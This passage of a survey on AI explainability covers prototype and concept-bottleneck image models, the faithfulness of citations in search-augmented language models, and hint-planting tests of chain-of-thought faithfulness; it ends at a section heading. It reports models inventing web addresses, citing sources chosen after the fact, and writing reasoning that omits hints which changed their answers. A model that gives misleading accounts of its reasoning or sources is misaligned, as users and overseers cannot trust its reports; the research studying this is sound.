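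Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the ordinary network on cropped photographs. ProtoPNet was more accurate in two cases, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate in four, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Adding the totals of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8 percent accuracy, about the same as a good black box at 85.1 percent, but this used three networks against one, and the combined explanation draws on thousands more prototypes. On uncropped photographs, the combination reached 80.8 percent and the best competing model 86.5 percent. These results roughly support Rudin's claim about accuracy, though ProtoPNet was a few points less accurate in most of the comparisons.

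The explanation is faithful in that the model computes its output from these similarities and weights. The pictures are less reliable. ProtoPNet draws a box around the head because the best-matching cell is at that position, but in deep networks a cell's numbers can depend on most of the photograph. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, note that such cells need not correspond to the part of the image at their position. The background or the tail may have contributed to a match that the user attributes to the head.

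### Whether people can use the matches

A user also has to agree that the matching parts look alike. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that ProtoPNet can treat patches as similar when people see no similarity, and that someone could exploit this. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) examined the question with 950 people recruited online, in 19 studies of 50 people each, covering ProtoPNet and three other methods. ProtoTree checks for one prototype at a time, with each result determining the next check. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches, much as MedicalPatchNet does, and Grad-CAM draws heat maps afterwards for an ordinary network.

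In one task, participants saw an image of a bird, a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four candidate species and had to choose the correct species. Kim and colleagues removed the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Right choice among four, when the model was right |
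|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

ProtoPNet's explanations helped a little. People believed its wrong predictions less often than its correct ones, and random guessing among four options would be right only 25 percent of the time. But they still believed more than half of the wrong predictions. If half of a set of predictions were wrong, a typical participant would judge about 60 percent of the set correctly, compared with 50 percent by chance.

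The choice among four is a weaker test than it looks, because a participant could succeed by working out which species the model preferred. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues used only photographs that the model had classified correctly. In the Grad-CAM group, the share of correct choices fell from 71.2 percent on photographs the network had classified correctly to 26.4 percent, close to chance, on those it had misclassified. ProtoPNet might have done better, but the study did not test it on misclassified photographs.

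Kim and colleagues also asked participants how similar the matching parts looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's similarity scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, neither statistically significant. The reported p-values are consistent with a calculation on only about ten points, so the ProtoPNet result is weak evidence, though it doesn't show agreement between participants and the model.

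The participants were not birdwatchers, and they saw a simplified display without ProtoPNet's scores and weights. An expert might notice that two wing patterns differ in a way that matters. Still, the study casts doubt on the idea that interpretable designs give people usable reasons. A person can inspect how ProtoPNet adds up its similarity scores, but she has to judge the similarities herself, and her judgments may be quite different from the model's scores. The participants did like having explanations. On average, they would have given them up only for a model that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

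### Naming the attributes first

ProtoPNet shows that two image patches are similar, but the user has to guess whether colour, shape or texture made them match. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by using named attributes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern networks. Its bird model first estimates 112 yes-or-no attributes from the photograph, such as whether the wing is black. It then scores each species with a weighted sum of those estimates, without using the photograph again.

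Suppose a small model of this kind has to distinguish downy woodpeckers from hairy woodpeckers. The two look very similar, but the hairy has a longer bill and the downy usually has dark marks on its outer tail feathers.

| Attribute | Model's estimate | Weight for downy | Weight for hairy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White back | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Bill about as long as the head | 0.2 | −3 | 3 |
| Marks on outer tail feathers | 0.5 | 2 | −2 |

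The score for downy is 1.8 − 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.2, and the score for hairy is 1.8 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 1.4, so the model picks downy. A user who can see that the bill is long changes the long-bill value from 0.2 to 1. The downy score falls to 1.8 − 3 + 1 = −0.2, the hairy score rises to 1.8 + 3 − 1 = 3.8, and the model switches to hairy. This kind of explanation is promising to check because the user only has to look at the bill and doesn't need to know either species.

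Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in several ways. In *independent* training, the first stage learns to estimate attributes, and the second learns to name species from the true attributes. In *joint* training, both stages learn together, so mistakes about the species also change how the model estimates attributes. The ordinary network identified 82.5 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 80.1 percent for the jointly trained model and 76.0 percent for the independently trained one. On knee X-rays, the concept models estimated ten signs of arthritis and then graded its severity, and they were at least as accurate as the ordinary network.

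On a severity scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten signs reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues used a program, not a radiologist, to make these corrections from the data set's labels. They describe the bird results as optimistic because real people make mistakes about attributes. In one joint model that put too much emphasis on the final grade, replacing the estimates with the true values made the predictions slightly worse. Evidently that model's estimates had come to represent something other than what they were named for.

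### Information that the names do not convey

This problem is called *leakage*. For example, the model might give "long bill" an estimate of 0.20 for downy woodpeckers and 0.24 for another short-billed species. A user would read both numbers as meaning that the bill is probably short, but the second stage can learn to use the difference to separate the species. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model that labels people as male stores the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

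Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the final answer with the inequality

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true attribute, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the species. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The model leaks if its estimate of the bill reveals more about the species than the bill itself does. An estimate can also leak information about another attribute, for example if the "long bill" score depends on the colour of the wing. Researchers can only approximate these quantities for real models, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested their approximation mainly on synthetic data.

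Saralajew and colleagues had a classifier predict each bird's species from the attributes that people had recorded for its photograph. The best accuracy was 37.5 percent, whereas concept models routinely exceed 70 percent on the same birds. This gap suggests that much of the concept models' accuracy comes from something other than the named attributes. However, 37.5 percent is not a strict limit, because the recorded attributes contain mistakes and a network may detect shades of colour that a yes-or-no label loses.

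Part of the trouble is that Koh and colleagues gave every bird of the same species identical attributes. They chose these by majority vote within each species because the records were noisy. A photograph of a bird with its legs hidden still has a label for leg colour. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the records for individual photographs only 82 percent of the time. A model that reported only what was visible would therefore score about 82 percent on attributes, yet the bird models score 95 percent or more. They can do this by recognising the species first and then reporting its typical attributes, whereas the explanation implies that they identify the species from the attributes.

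Saralajew and colleagues tested a *concept embedding model*, a popular variant that represents each attribute by a list of numbers as well as the single score it shows users. When they blurred the part of the bird that an attribute describes, this score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 percent of cases.

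### What it costs to reduce leakage

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every estimate to yes or no before the second stage. Rounding removes differences like the one between 0.20 and 0.24, but eight yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish 256 species, and the bird models have 112 such answers. In Saralajew and colleagues' tests, a classifier given only the estimates of a standard concept model with majority-vote labels identified the species correctly 69.0 percent of the time. Rounding the estimates reduced this to 68.5 percent. With labels for individual photographs, rounding reduced accuracy from 57.2 to 52.1 percent.

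Restricting what each estimate can depend on works much better. Saralajew and colleagues trained models only to estimate attributes, then measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify the species from those estimates. The classifier reached 72 percent when the network could use the whole bird. It reached 43 percent when each estimate had to come from a single patch 33 pixels wide, which is close to what the recorded attributes support. Attribute accuracy also fell, from 95.8 to 90.4 percent. Joint training raised species accuracy to 55 percent but lowered attribute accuracy to 70.6 percent.

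Researchers can therefore reduce leakage, but on this data set doing so lowered species accuracy by 29 percentage points. Even then, the estimates did not always measure the attributes they were named after. With majority-vote labels, the patch used to estimate a head attribute was near the head 80 percent of the time, but the patch used for a body attribute was near the body only 18 percent of the time. The model had mostly learned to estimate attributes of bodies, wings and tails from the head, since the head identifies the species. Training on labels for individual photographs raised the figure for bodies to 46 percent, but species accuracy fell to 25 percent.

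Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this trade-off is often not worthwhile, because any practical list of concepts is incomplete. If nobody thought to include scales, a model without leakage may be unable to recognise a reptile. He proposes training models to stay accurate when someone fills in all the true concepts, and argues that such models can use the extra information and still respond properly to corrections. He adds that if its concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either.

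That last point seems hasty. A model that uses only three attributes may be inaccurate, but a user can reconstruct its prediction from those three. With leakage, the display omits part of the reason, even if corrections work well. A developer who mainly wants people to be able to correct the system may reasonably accept this, but an incomplete display is a poor basis for a letter telling someone why a decision went against them. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage is harmless, but want developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

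A low leakage score is not sufficient either, because a model can get one by not using its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on two measures of leakage. On leakage about the answer, concept embedding models scored 0.098, nearly twice the 0.052 of the standard kind. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

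*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of attributes with an ordinary sentence. One model describes the picture, and another classifies it from the description alone. The two are trained separately, so the classifier's errors can't lead the first model to hide signals in its wording. But separate training may not prevent the problem with the birds' heads. The network that reached 72 percent had also learned its attributes without any training on species, and a captioning model that recognises a species could likewise describe a typical member instead of the bird in the photograph.

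### Concepts in language models

Developers have only recently begun to build named concepts into the structure of language models, according to *From Found to Designed* (2026). *Concept Layers* (2025) modifies an existing model by converting its internal numbers at some layer into scores for named concepts, which a person can read and change before the computation continues. *Chat-CBM* (2025) keeps an image model's concepts but gives their names to a language model, which then predicts the class. A user can correct a concept in words or add one that the designers left out. This makes corrections easier, but it replaces a weighted sum that a user could check by hand with a language model that is itself a black box.

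The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same trade-off in language models as in image classifiers, since a fixed list of concepts may discard information that the task needs. Some designs add a second channel for the missing information and train it to exclude anything the concepts already cover. This protects the meaning of the concepts, but the part of the answer that comes from the second channel has no named reason.

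Another response is to use far more concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a language model with more than 100,000 concepts. Its developers hope to reach millions. A longer list is less likely to leave out something important, but it is harder to check. The audit of the bird models was possible because people had recorded the attributes and marked the body parts in nearly 12,000 photographs. Even those records were too noisy to determine how accurate an honest model should be.

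## Answers that cite their sources

A language model can also support its answer with external sources that anyone can inspect. Search assistants such as Perplexity and ChatGPT's web search put links to web pages after the sentences in their replies. The reader can check a sentence against the linked page, which usually takes less time than researching the question herself.

### How a system finds and attaches sources

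Most of these systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search program finds relevant text and adds it to the question before the language model writes anything. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built several versions for a benchmark called ALCE. The basic version works as follows:

1. A program divides the documents, such as the whole of Wikipedia, into passages of 100 words.
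2. A search program finds the 100 passages that best match the question.
3. The language model receives the question, the top five passages, each with a number, and an instruction to cite them.
4. The model writes its answer and puts the numbers of the supporting passages after each sentence.

A system can instead add citations after writing the answer. The model answers using only what it learned in training, and a search program then attaches the best-matching passage to each sentence.

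Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches using a 2023 version of ChatGPT. The questions had more than one correct answer, such as when the United States broke away from England (1776, when it declared independence, or 1783, when the peace treaty was signed). Accuracy was similar, with the answers containing 40.4 percent of the known correct facts when the model had the passages and 38.3 percent when it did not. But the cited passages fully supported 73.6 percent of the sentences when the model cited as it wrote, and only 26.7 percent when a program added the citations later. An answer written from memory can include details that appear in none of the retrieved passages, and the program still cited the closest match.

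A model that cites sources as it writes still depends on the search to find them. In this data set, the top five passages contained only 56.8 percent of the correct answers, so the model often had nothing suitable to cite.

Two earlier systems had shown that language models could learn to give sources. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model searched, followed links and saved quotations, then wrote its answer from them. The developers wanted quotations mainly so that the people rating the answers could check facts without doing their own research. In 56 percent of comparisons, raters preferred the model's answers to those written by people using the same browser. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite. The program blocked any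 wording inside a quotation that did not appear word for word in a retrieved page. Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80 percent of factual questions and 67 percent of questions that called for an explanation.

### Four checks on a citation

MYCIN's rules left out the reason for not giving tetracycline to young children. A modern system might supply it in the sentence "Tetracycline can permanently discolour children's teeth", followed by a link. An auditor can check four things about that link:

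- whether the page exists
- whether it is on the topic
- whether it supports the sentence
- whether the model used it to write the sentence

A page about treating acne with tetracycline may be relevant to a sentence about the drug's effect on teeth without supporting it, if the page doesn't mention teeth. A dental textbook could fully support the sentence even if the model wrote it from memory and found the textbook later. The citation is faithful only if the model used the textbook to write the sentence. None of the four checks establishes that the cited page is correct.

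### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define two measures of support. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the sentence they follow. Suppose a system gives this four-sentence answer, with letters for the cited pages:

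| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages cover | Sentence supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetracycline can permanently discolour children's teeth. | A, B | A covers all of it; B is about tooth whitening | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and bones. | C | C covers only teeth | No | 0 of 1 |
| Doctors avoid giving it to children under eight and to pregnant women. | A, D | A covers only children; D covers only pregnant women | Yes | 2 of 2 |
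| Doxycycline, a related drug, stains teeth less. | None | – | No | – |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50 percent. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 3/5, or 60 percent. Pages A and D each support only part of the sentence about who should avoid the drug, but together they support all of it, so both count. Page C also gives partial support, but no other page supports the missing part about bones, so it doesn't count. A system that cited every available page after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

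Liu and colleagues had people make these judgments, which is slow and expensive. Gao and colleagues automated them with a smaller model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the text P implies the sentence s, and 0 otherwise. A sentence with a set of cited passages C counts as supported if φ(C, s) = 1. A citation c to a supported sentence is irrelevant if

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1,

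meaning that c does not support the sentence alone and the other passages support it without c. Citations to an unsupported sentence never count. For the tetracycline answer, this method also gives 50 and 60 percent.

The two methods can give different results for redundant sources. Suppose the sentence about children and pregnant women also cited page E, which again covers only children. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, all three citations would count. The formula would reject both A and E, because removing either one would leave the sentence fully supported. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the formula may penalise generous citing too heavily, and that some sentences need no citation. Liu and colleagues disagree on the second point. They want a source for every statement about the outside world, even that the Pope is Catholic, because what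 is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

A system can also score well without being useful. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top search result and citing it earned almost perfect citation scores. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four commercial AI search engines and had 34 annotators check the results. Citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported their sentence. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less precise citations. Liu and colleagues suspect that some engines closely paraphrased the pages they cited, which made the citations precise but added material the user hadn't asked about.

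More recent evaluations often replace the implication model with a general-purpose language model as judge, so an auditor also needs to check the judge. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes this approach as potentially more accurate and flexible.

### Invented web addresses

A program can test whether a cited page exists without any judge. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) collected the 23,269 web addresses that ten systems cited in answering 100 research questions, and had a program request each page. If a page failed to load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. If they found one, they treated the page as having gone offline. Otherwise, they treated it as invented.

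| System | Addresses that failed | Addresses classed as invented |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |

Each of the ten systems, which date from 2024 and 2025, invented between 3.0 and 13.3 percent of its addresses. Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7 percent of their addresses overall, compared with 4.8 percent for ordinary models with search. The agents' figure mostly reflects Google's product, which supplied nearly three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent did better than most of the ordinary models. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't examine its design.

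They describe their figures as lower bounds, but the method can err in both directions. A real page that nobody archived counts as invented if it has since disappeared. An invented address can also count as real if the archive has stored an error page under it.

Dead web addresses in citations are fairly easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking addresses, so they could replace bad ones before finishing their answers. On 435 questions, the share of dead addresses fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of addresses, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated requests, but when the team tried a sample of these in a real browser, most worked or at least existed. In a preliminary test, a smaller model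 kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. The tool also checks only whether a page exists, so a model could replace an invented address with a real page that doesn't support the sentence.

### Real sources that do not support the sentence

One AI system was asked about the long-term safety of certain vaccines. It reported an efficacy of about 91 percent against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a paper by its ID in PubMed, the main database of medical research. The ID was real, but it belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly correct, and the system had named the right trial in the text of its answer.

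*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports an audit of three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.1. The models had ten tools for searching biomedical databases and answered unsolved biomedical questions, so they could not simply reproduce a known answer and its usual source. Of the 4,863 identifiers they cited, about 35, or 0.7 percent, did not exist. Many of these were trial registration numbers that GLM-5.1 had supplied from memory instead of copying from a search result.

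Jeong then had GLM-5.1, one of the audited language models, read the title and abstract of each real paper and judge whether it supported the claim. The model rated 37.4 percent of the citations as supporting the claim, 46.7 percent as partly supporting it, and 15.9 percent as not supporting it at all. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own citations, since it rated them worst, although there were only 97 of them. A model from another company, Claude Opus 4.7, put the share that gave no support at 10.6 percent. A person without medical expertise did a small check and found an even lower share, but agreed with the models much less often than the models agreed with each other. The figure of 15.9 percent may therefore be too high.

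However, most of these citations did not meet the standard of full support that Liu and colleagues apply to sentences. Some of the partly supported claims may have had full support in the body of the paper, which the judge didn't read. When Jeong had a judge read the full text for 149 citations, 16.1 percent had no support, almost the same share as before.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in general research reports. They gave 130 research queries to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and developers of open models. A program extracted each link and its sentence, then loaded the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The team reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of citations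 that passed each check.

| Model | Link works | On the topic | Supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |

GPT-5.4's links almost always worked and nearly always led to relevant pages, but fewer than half of the pages supported the sentence that cited them. Onweller and colleagues call this last measure factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the sentence, so a true sentence fails if the page leaves the fact out.

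Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. When GPT-5.4 could use its tools only twice, 78.6 percent of its citations supported their sentences, compared with 45.9 percent at a limit of 10 uses and 16.7 percent at 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 80.0, 74.4 and 57.9 percent. The average drop from the lowest limit to the highest was 42 percentage points, but at least 92 percent of links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

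The scoring may explain part of the decline. The judge assessed each page separately, so a sentence that needs two pages to support it, like the one about children and pregnant women, would fail twice. Deeper searches probably produce more such sentences. The program also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, whether or not the model intended that. The rates are given without counts or margins of error, so a figure of 78.6 percent could come from as few as 14 citations. Checking the sentences that combine sources by hand would show how much of the drop is due to the models.

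### Citations chosen to fit a finished answer

GopherCite wrote its answer before it selected a quotation. Menick and colleagues express this as

P(answer, quotation | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quotation | answer, question, documents).

The model had the documents from the start, so they may have shaped the answer, but it selected the supporting quotation after writing the answer. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not ensure that the quotation reflects the model's reason for the answer.

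Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also helped to cause it. They use the term *post-rationalization* for when a model produces an answer from memory and then finds a passage that matches. The output can look the same whether or not this happens, so they devised a test for it. They used Command R+, a large model that Cohere had trained to give answers with sources.

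1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them. Asked for the biggest penguin, for example, it names the emperor penguin.
2. The researchers copy the short phrase that carries the citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different passage.
3. They ask the question again and record whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

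A passage that ends with the words "Emperor penguin" but contains no other information about which penguin is biggest doesn't support the answer, so a model that cites it is probably matching words. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else. These figures cover only the 63 to 70 percent of cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer.

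In one version of the test, citations followed planted words 57 percent of the time. Wallat and colleagues summarise this by describing up to 57 percent of citations as unfaithful, but the figure doesn't measure how many citations are unfaithful in ordinary answers.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

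Khan and Bhuyan also added a control. They ran the test without the planted words and subtracted the result:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted).

Their main measure uses relevant but uncited passages, so its control rate is zero by construction. Removing the added words restores the original text, and the model then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that statement. For random passages, the control rate was 0.2 percent.

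The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of such a passage counts, the citation rate is 100 percent without the planted words, because the researchers chose these passages for being cited. Without this control, the rate of 79 to 90 percent after the planting would look like very widespread post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan's main results therefore count only citations attached to the statement in question.

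They applied the test to four sets of questions. They also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct final answers. The table gives the attributable rate in percent.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
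| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

On two of the three Wikipedia-based sets, about one in seven of the base model's citations followed the planted words, and on the third, one in eleven did. The rate was much lower for web pages, and Khan and Bhuyan could not determine why. The drop from 57 percent in the earlier study is not evidence of progress, because the two teams used different models and planted different words. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every case, including those in which the original phrase did not reappear.

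Training that rewarded correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. None of the agents did significantly better than the base model, and R-Search did significantly worse on web pages, by 3.0 percentage points. This is to be expected, since an agent that cites the wrong passage still earns its full reward if its answer is right. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, but it could have missed a smaller one. It also gave the agents a fixed set of passages, whereas they normally run their own searches, so the training might still help in ordinary use.

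The test can overcount unfaithful citations. The planted words really are in the passage, so a model that cites it may just be following an instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan mention this possibility but did not check the flagged cases by hand. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model could answer from memory and then carefully pick a passage that supports the answer, and planted words would not mislead it. Wallat and colleagues describe a more direct test, altering the relevant fact in the cited passage, but they did not run it. If someone changed the actor's name in the article about Ledger, an answer that depended on the article should change too. Researchers use similar tests on the reasoning that models write out, which the next section covers.

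### Does it matter whether the model used the source?

A reader who wants to know whether tetracycline stains teeth may not care how the system produced its answer. A dental textbook that supports the answer is just as useful if the system found it afterwards. People also look up references for things they already know. A good source can work much like the factors 89 and 97, which show that 8,633 is not prime however a program found them.

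But a source is weaker evidence than a multiplication, because it may be wrong or unrepresentative. A program that looks for a page to match a finished sentence will tend to pass over pages that contradict it, and the web contains support for many false claims. Menick and colleagues saw this problem when they tested GopherCite on questions designed around common misconceptions. It could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources, and they concluded that a claim can be false even when a document supports it. Faithful citations alone would not solve this. A system that reads its sources first can still answer wrongly if its search returns only one side, so it also has to look for evidence against its answer.

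Wallat and colleagues argue that faithfulness matters most when readers cannot easily judge whether a source supports an answer, as with long legal or medical documents. Readers then have to trust that the system worked from the document. For example, when a tenant asks what her lease requires if she moves out early, a model could describe the usual terms from memory and cite a clause that roughly agrees, but miss an unusual condition two pages later. The answer would then describe her lease poorly, even if the cited clause supported every sentence.

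When a journal retracts a paper, developers may also want to find the answers that depended on it, and a list of citations helps only if it reflects what the model used. For a reader who opens the source and understands it, though, the most important thing is whether it supports the answer. The later section on what people do with evidence covers how often readers do that.

### Tracing an answer to its context or its training data

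Some tools try to establish what an answer depended on, without relying on the citations that the model wrote. ContextCite, a method from researchers at MIT, does this for the text that a model received with the question. It removes random selections of sentences or passages, usually a few dozen times, and each time computes the probability p that the model would write the same answer. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

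log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is 1 if passage i was present and 0 if it was missing. The weight wᵢ estimates how much passage i contributed. The approach resembles LIME, with passages in place of an applicant's debts and missed payments, and ContextCite prefers formulas in which most of the weights are zero.

Suppose passages A and B both state that tetracycline stains teeth, and C is about something else. The model gives its answer with probability 0.9 if it has at least one of A and B, and 0.1 if it has neither. On the scale of the formula, these probabilities are about 2.2 and −2.2. Without the preference for zero weights, a fit over all combinations gives A and B a weight of 2.2 each and C a weight of 0. Both useful passages get credit, as they should, but the formula wrongly predicts that removing A alone would make the answer less likely. If the model had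 already learned the fact in training, the answer's probability would stay high whichever passages were removed, and all the weights would be near zero. A citation would then misrepresent where the answer came from, although the cited passage might still support it.

A large weight doesn't show that a passage supports the answer either. If a model wrongly applies a passage about adults to children, removing the passage may well change the answer, so the passage gets a large weight. The reader still has to compare the passage with the sentence in the answer.

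OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, searches a model's training data for long stretches of an answer that appear there word for word. It highlights these stretches and shows the documents that contain them. It works for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. An index lets it search trillions of words and word fragments within seconds.

Suppose OLMoTrace finds the sentence about tetracycline and children's teeth in a patient leaflet. This shows that the leaflet was in the training data and that the model could have learned the sentence from it. But the model may have learned the fact from other pages that worded it differently, which an exact search cannot find. The tool's developers caution against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. The same words could also appear in a forum post that calls the risk a myth. To find out whether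 the leaflet affected the answer, the institute would have to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. Leaving out one leaflet would probably change nothing, because the data contain so many similar pages.

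## Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. They can also write a *self-explanation* afterwards, when someone asks why they gave that answer. Both read like a person's account of their own thinking, and researchers often treat them that way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI presented the chain of thought as a way to make a model interpretable.

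Writing out a chain of reasoning can help a model produce its answer. The model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and before each one it runs the text so far through a fixed series of layers. Each run is called a *forward pass*. A hard problem may need more steps than one pass allows. Asked for 47 × 38, a model can write "47 × 40 = 1,880", then "47 × 2 = 94", and then subtract to get 1,786. Later passes take the intermediate results as input, so the written text serves as memory. If the model instead answers 1,786 at once and then explains that it multiplied by 40 and subtracted, the explanation cannot have affected the answer.

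Much of a model's computation appears in neither kind of text, and its answer may in effect be settled before it writes the first step. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that a model has no access to the process behind its answer. It writes a self-explanation the same way it writes any other text, so the explanation is unlikely to come from introspection. Researchers can compare the text with the computation inside the model, which the next section covers, but in most tests they change the model's input and observe what it writes.

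### Planting a hint

The best-known test plants a hint and checks whether the chain mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. Count how many of those chains mention the professor.

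Suppose a researcher asks 200 questions, and the cue changes 50 of the answers to C. If the chains for 15 of those 50 answers mention the professor, the rate is 30 percent. In the other 35 chains, the model gives some other reason for choosing C, although it did not choose C without the cue.

Some of a model's answers change by chance when it answers the same question twice. If 5 of the 50 answers would have changed to C without the hint, the hint did not influence those 5, and the share of the rest whose chains report its influence would be 15/45, or 33 percent. Careful studies therefore measure how often the model picks the hinted option when there is no hint.

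Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an authority, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out, this result refutes a simple account in which the question shapes the chain and the chain alone determines the answer.

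In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran the test with six types of hint on two *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains before answering. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it.

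### Rates by model and type of hint

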